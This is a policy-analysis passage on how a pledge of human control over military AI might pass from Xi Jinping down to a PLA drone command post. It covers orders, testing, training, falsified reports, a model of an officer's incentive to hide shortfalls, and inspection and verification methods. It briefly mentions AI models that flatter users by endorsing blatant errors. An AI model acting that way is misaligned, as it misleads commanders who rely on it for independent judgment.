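Either leader could order his forces to keep a person in charge of every attack. Xi would find it easier to reorganise the PLA around that order, although the purges have left acting officers in many of the posts responsible for carrying it out. Trump would face more delay, but outsiders could see some of it. His June memorandum set a public deadline for the new directive, so they know that none had been published by the end of September. They would have no such deadline for judging an order from Xi.

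Xi's promises have lasted better so far, mainly because he has stayed in office. Biden left office two months after Lima, and his successor cancelled the strictest rule that supported the pledge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and whatever he agreed to in Shenzhen will then depend on the next president unless Congress has made it law. Xi has no fixed departure date, but his hold over the generals may end when he leaves.

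A Chinese pledge can outlast the leader who made it. In 1964 China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and every leader since has kept that pledge as official policy. It lasted because it became state doctrine, without a legislature or court to defend it. Human control of military AI could become doctrine in the same way. A single remark to a foreign president is far from doctrine, though Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI in general may be a start.

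Neither system finds hidden misconduct quickly. The toxin stayed in its laboratory for five years, and corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force went on for up to eight. The larger difference is that the president's opponents and foreign governments often learn of misconduct discovered in the United States, whereas Xi can learn of a breach and tell nobody. This American advantage shrinks where secrecy is greatest. If an AI system in the nuclear warning network performed badly, Congress might hear about it only in a closed briefing from the officers who ran the system.

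Chinese authorities punish the breaches they find more severely than US authorities do. Two former defence ministers have received suspended death sentences for corruption, while nobody is known to have been prosecuted for keeping the CIA's shellfish toxin. Congress responded to the CIA scandals mainly by changing the system, setting up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. This did little to make individual officials fear punishment, but it meant that they would have to hide any later breach from more people.

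The two systems differ most when the leader himself breaks the commitment. Nobody in China could make Xi keep a promise he decided to drop. In the United States, Congress could refuse to pay for a weapon, and a court could enforce a statute against the president. But they would be upholding American law, and many members of Congress would see no reason to hold the Pentagon to a promise made to China. Beijing would get more protection from a rule Congress adopted for its own reasons, such as keeping American drones from killing American troops.

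## One pledge followed from the summit to a combat unit

Suppose Xi accepts that he made the narrowest of the Shenzhen promises Bessent described, and wants the PLA to keep it. Lawder and Chiacu quote the promise as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". It would have to get from Xi to a command post in the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan. An imaginary AI system there watches radar and satellite data and proposes a drone attack when it detects a hostile fleet. A duty officer must approve the proposal before the drones take off.

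### From Xi's decision to a written order

Xi would first have to decide, with little expert help, which operations are major and what the human must do in them. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, noted in August that the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, had no chief for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. If Xi told his staff only to "ensure human control", any detail about what the human must do would be lost at the first step.

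Outsiders would probably not see the decision itself. They could look for a change in the *PLA Daily*, but the newspaper already supports the principle. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that asserted the human commander's final authority over operations using AI, and 153 in 2025. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that one from New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI must remain a tool guided by human judgment. More articles like these would not show that Xi had decided anything. A new phrase that suddenly appeared in many articles, such as a definition of a "major" operation, would be better evidence.

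CMC staff would then turn the decision into a written order. China announces some orders about weapons. In February 2022 Xi signed regulations on testing and assessing military equipment, which run to 56 articles in 11 chapters, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). Three years later he signed revised rules on equipment research that cover quality control and acceptance procedures, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised rules on military equipment research* (2025). Both announcements only briefly outline the contents, so outsiders might learn that China had rules on human control without learning what they required.

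A written order matters because officers can be punished for disobeying it. Since 1 January 2026, the PLA's disciplinary rules have explicitly listed failure to comply with CMC orders as a violation, according to The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to 'prioritise strict political discipline'* (2025). An officer who ignored a remark Xi had made to Trump would not have disobeyed an order.

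But the drafters could easily write an order that changes nothing, for example by requiring only a commander's signature, which any large operation presumably needs already. A useful order would specify who approves an attack, what information that person must see, how long they must have to decide, and how they can recall the drones. Suppose the drafters do this well and give the duty officer at least three minutes.

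### Equipment, testing and training

Engineers now have to build the three minutes into the system, and testers have to check that they did. A researcher at a Beijing military think tank told the South China Morning Post that the 2022 regulations let the PLA make the final decision on new weapons because it uses them. The PLA could therefore reject a system that rushes its operator. But the PLA would be deciding whether a weapon it wants passes, and Xi has told it to judge its modernisation by combat capability.

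Chinese specialists have doubted whether anyone can test such systems properly. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI, 20 of them by PLA-affiliated authors. Some specialists wrote that testing an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario is not feasible. Others complained about the cost of tests and the lack of standards, or wanted manufacturers to test each component before linking it to others, because a drone may work alone but fail in a swarm. The articles are old for a fast-moving field, and Bresnick warns that even PLA authors may not have known about the army's latest systems. But better software has not solved the problem of untested scenarios, and more capable systems probably have more of them.

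Purchasing documents would give outsiders their best view of this step. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, some of them for AI systems that support commanders' decisions. If the order had reached the PLA's buyers, later requests should start to require approval screens, tamper-proof logs and a minimum decision time. Such requests would be stronger evidence than another newspaper article, because the PLA would have to pay for these features. The absence of such requests would prove little, because the most sensitive requirements may appear only in secret contracts.

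Next, the theatre command has to train its duty officers. *Military Rules Before Algorithms*, an October 2026 article in the *PLA Daily*, argued that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through new organisation, tactics and command. The same applies to human control, since an approval button is little use to an officer who has never practised refusing. In a good exercise, the system would sometimes propose an attack on a fishing fleet, and the umpires would fail any officer who approved it rather than reward whoever approved attacks fastest.

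Competition over AI would affect the agreement here, despite Bessent's statement that it would not. The theatre command trains to fight an enemy that may also use AI to act quickly, and the imagined American fleet can move or fire while the duty officer checks a proposal.

The *PLA Daily*'s accounts of exercises might show outsiders how the training was going, particularly if the paper criticised an officer for approving an attack too quickly. Crews of foreign ships and aircraft might notice whether drones turned back when they lost contact with their operators. Photographs of the drones would be less useful because they would not show how much a drone can do by itself. Stokes (2024) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that software for planning and command is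 even harder to observe by satellite.

### Reports back to Xi

Suppose that in the spring exercise the duty officer gets only 90 seconds. The unit truthfully reports that a human approved every attack. The theatre command then reports that all its units kept humans in control, and the CMC's staff condense this into one line for Xi. Nobody has lied, but Xi does not learn that the officer had only 90 seconds.

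Poor records would make the missing detail hard to recover. Researchers from the Dalian Naval Academy, cited by Bresnick, wrote that some military data existed only on paper and that staff seldom digitised it. Other authors described difficulty sharing data between the PLA's services. An inspector comparing approval times in navy and air force units might find no common record.

AI could give Xi a less accurate picture of the PLA. Lim argues that systems which learn from readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records will absorb any falsehoods that frightened officers put in those sources. The *PLA Daily* discusses parts of this problem. In 2025 it published 77 articles linking AI to data quality, up from nine in 2018, and the phrase "data fabrication" appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connected the pressure the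 purges put on officers with the data that military AI needs. The PLA's specialists may have missed the connection or may be unable to publish it.

Systems that rely mainly on sensors are less vulnerable to false reports. For the same reason, a clock that automatically recorded how much time the duty officer had would be more reliable than a form the unit filled out.

Outsiders would see very little of this reporting. A published punishment for a false report about human control, or an amendment to the order after an exercise exposed a fault, would be good evidence that somebody was checking.

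### Why a commander cannot simply look

Even a theatre commander in the command post might not know whether the order was being carried out, because the human role may be only a software setting. One crew could set its drones to ask before each attack, while another set the same model to attack anything it identified as hostile within a chosen area. An inspector who saw the correct setting would not know what it had been the day before. The crew might not know either if they had configured it wrongly, a mistake some of the Chinese authors worried people would make with complex AI systems. The inspector would need a history of every change, stored where the crew could not edit it.

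Approval can also become a formality. Suppose the system presents 40 targets in two minutes and the duty officer approves them all. The log would show 40 human decisions, but the officer would have had an average of three seconds for each. A better test than checking the log would be to hide five false targets among the 40 and count how many the officer rejects.

Bresnick found that Chinese authors were already concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Some AI models make this worse by producing answers that users want to hear. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a *PLA Daily* article that called such answers a "severe threat", because a model may endorse even blatant errors. A commander who already expected an attack might ask such a model for an assessment and mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

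Under enough pressure, a unit might drop the rule. The duty officer may take the full three minutes in every exercise, but with missiles approaching, the commander might switch the system to automatic to save the unit. No peacetime inspection can rule this out. Some Chinese authors pointed out that China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. They worried that AI trained on data from these exercises would behave differently in war, and the same concern applies to the people supervising it.

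Missiles are easier to inspect than AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking SS-25. No equivalent measurement can predict what an AI model will decide. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even with complete access to the system's code, Xi might not know what it would propose in a crisis.

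### The colonel's choice

Suppose the colonel in charge of the command post knows that duty officers are getting 90 seconds instead of three minutes. Admitting this would damage the colonel's career by an amount R, perhaps through a lost promotion. Hiding it would do damage F if somebody found out, which has probability p. The expected damage from hiding it is therefore pF, and the colonel does better by hiding it when pF is less than R. The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units.

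| Situation | R | F | p | pF | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | Hide |
| Double the penalty for hiding | 10 | 80 | 0.2 | 16 | Admit |
| Same penalty, during a purge | 30 | 80 | 0.2 | 16 | Hide |
| Same purge, with better detection | 30 | 80 | 0.4 | 32 | Admit |

Doubling the penalty works as long as nothing else changes. But in a purge, investigators may treat any failure as a sign of disloyalty, so admitting one becomes more dangerous too. In the table, this triples R, and the colonel goes back to hiding the problem despite the doubled penalty.

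The colonel should admit the shortfall when the chance of discovery is greater than R divided by F. That threshold is 25 per cent at the start, falls to 12.5 per cent when the penalty doubles and rises to 37.5 per cent in the purge. A campaign that tripled the penalties for both admission and concealment would not change the threshold. With p still at 0.2, Xi would have to raise F above 150 to make the colonel honest during the purge by punishment alone. He can't raise it indefinitely, because an officer who already expects to lose everything has little more to fear.

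Harsher punishment can make discovery less likely, because if the colonel's superiors would share the blame, they have a reason to help with the concealment. Suppose their help halves the chance of discovery, p, to 0.1. Even without a purge, the expected penalty is then only 8 despite the doubled punishment, and concealment is again the better choice for the colonel.

Better detection makes hiding riskier without making admission more dangerous. It works especially well when inspections continue, because a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year adds up to about 49 per cent over three years if the inspections are independent. With F at 80, the expected penalty for hiding is then about 39, enough to make admission the better choice even in the purge. Xi could also lower R by protecting officers who report a problem within, say, a month of finding it.

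The PLA's current rules probably make it riskier both to file a false report and to admit the truth. They increase the penalty for a false report by targeting "fake combat capabilities", as The Star reported, and "fabricated training results", as Lim notes. But failure to comply with a CMC order is also a violation, so a colonel who admits to the 90 seconds may be confessing to an offence. The rules may treat a prompt admission more leniently, but the *PLA Daily* did not give their full details.

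Real officers won't calculate this precisely. Some will report a fault because they think human control is important, and others won't know they have one. Those who weigh the risk will act on their guess about p, so one well-publicised discovery could affect them more than a year of secret inspections.

### Raising the chance of discovery

Xi could start by sending inspectors who do not answer to the theatre command. They could arrive unannounced, plant false targets in the system's data and compare the duty officer's decisions with a log stored elsewhere. None of this would require giving foreigners access. However, the people who knew the software best would probably work for its manufacturer, which would have reasons to hide faults.

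Protected reporting would be easier, because a junior operator could tell the CMC's inspectors that a crew had switched off the approval step. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more confident that whistleblower programmes and interviews would work.

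Both works are about agreements between countries, under which staff might have to give evidence to foreigners. A PLA operator who did so would risk prosecution as a spy. A Chinese programme would more realistically report to Xi's own inspectors, which would help him find breaches but give Washington no information about them.

Meetings between the two militaries could give Xi information that had not come through his own officers. If an American aircraft saw a Chinese drone lose its link and still attack a practice target, American officers could raise the matter at a meeting such as the annual talks on maritime safety. The PLA's delegates might not pass the complaint on, so the American president might have to repeat it to Xi. In 2024 Bresnick thought military talks on AI were unlikely to produce binding agreements, but suggested that the two countries discuss testing standards. Such talks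 are limited because describing what an American aircraft saw could reveal how good its sensors are.

Outside verification would be much harder. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed these for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The layers might help establish how China had trained a large model. But a drone could carry its targeting model on a single small computer, and nobody watching China's data centres would know whether it had requested permission to fire. Much of the equipment is also not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip and sensor layers until research has advanced substantially.

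Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras. Monitoring a model in use is harder because inspectors must know about every copy. For the Eastern Theatre Command's drones, they would have to find each aircraft and check its software, and a crew could install another version after the inspectors left.

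Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem to verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research has civilian and military uses. They think military AI will probably be harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly. They want governments to agree on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, inspectors could examine without exposing secrets. The approval logs would be the most useful for checking this pledge, but they would also show an enemy how fast a Chinese command post could respond. The PLA would therefore have a strong reason to withhold them, as the Pentagon would with its own.

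National intelligence is the only one of the six layers that does not need China's cooperation. American agencies might intercept a message about the 90 seconds or recruit someone who knew about them, and the president could then tell Xi. Officers who learned that their failures could reach Xi through Washington would have to raise their estimate of p. But Xi's investigators would look for the source, and the Americans might lose it. So the Americans would probably keep quiet about a rushed exercise and warn Xi only about something more dangerous.
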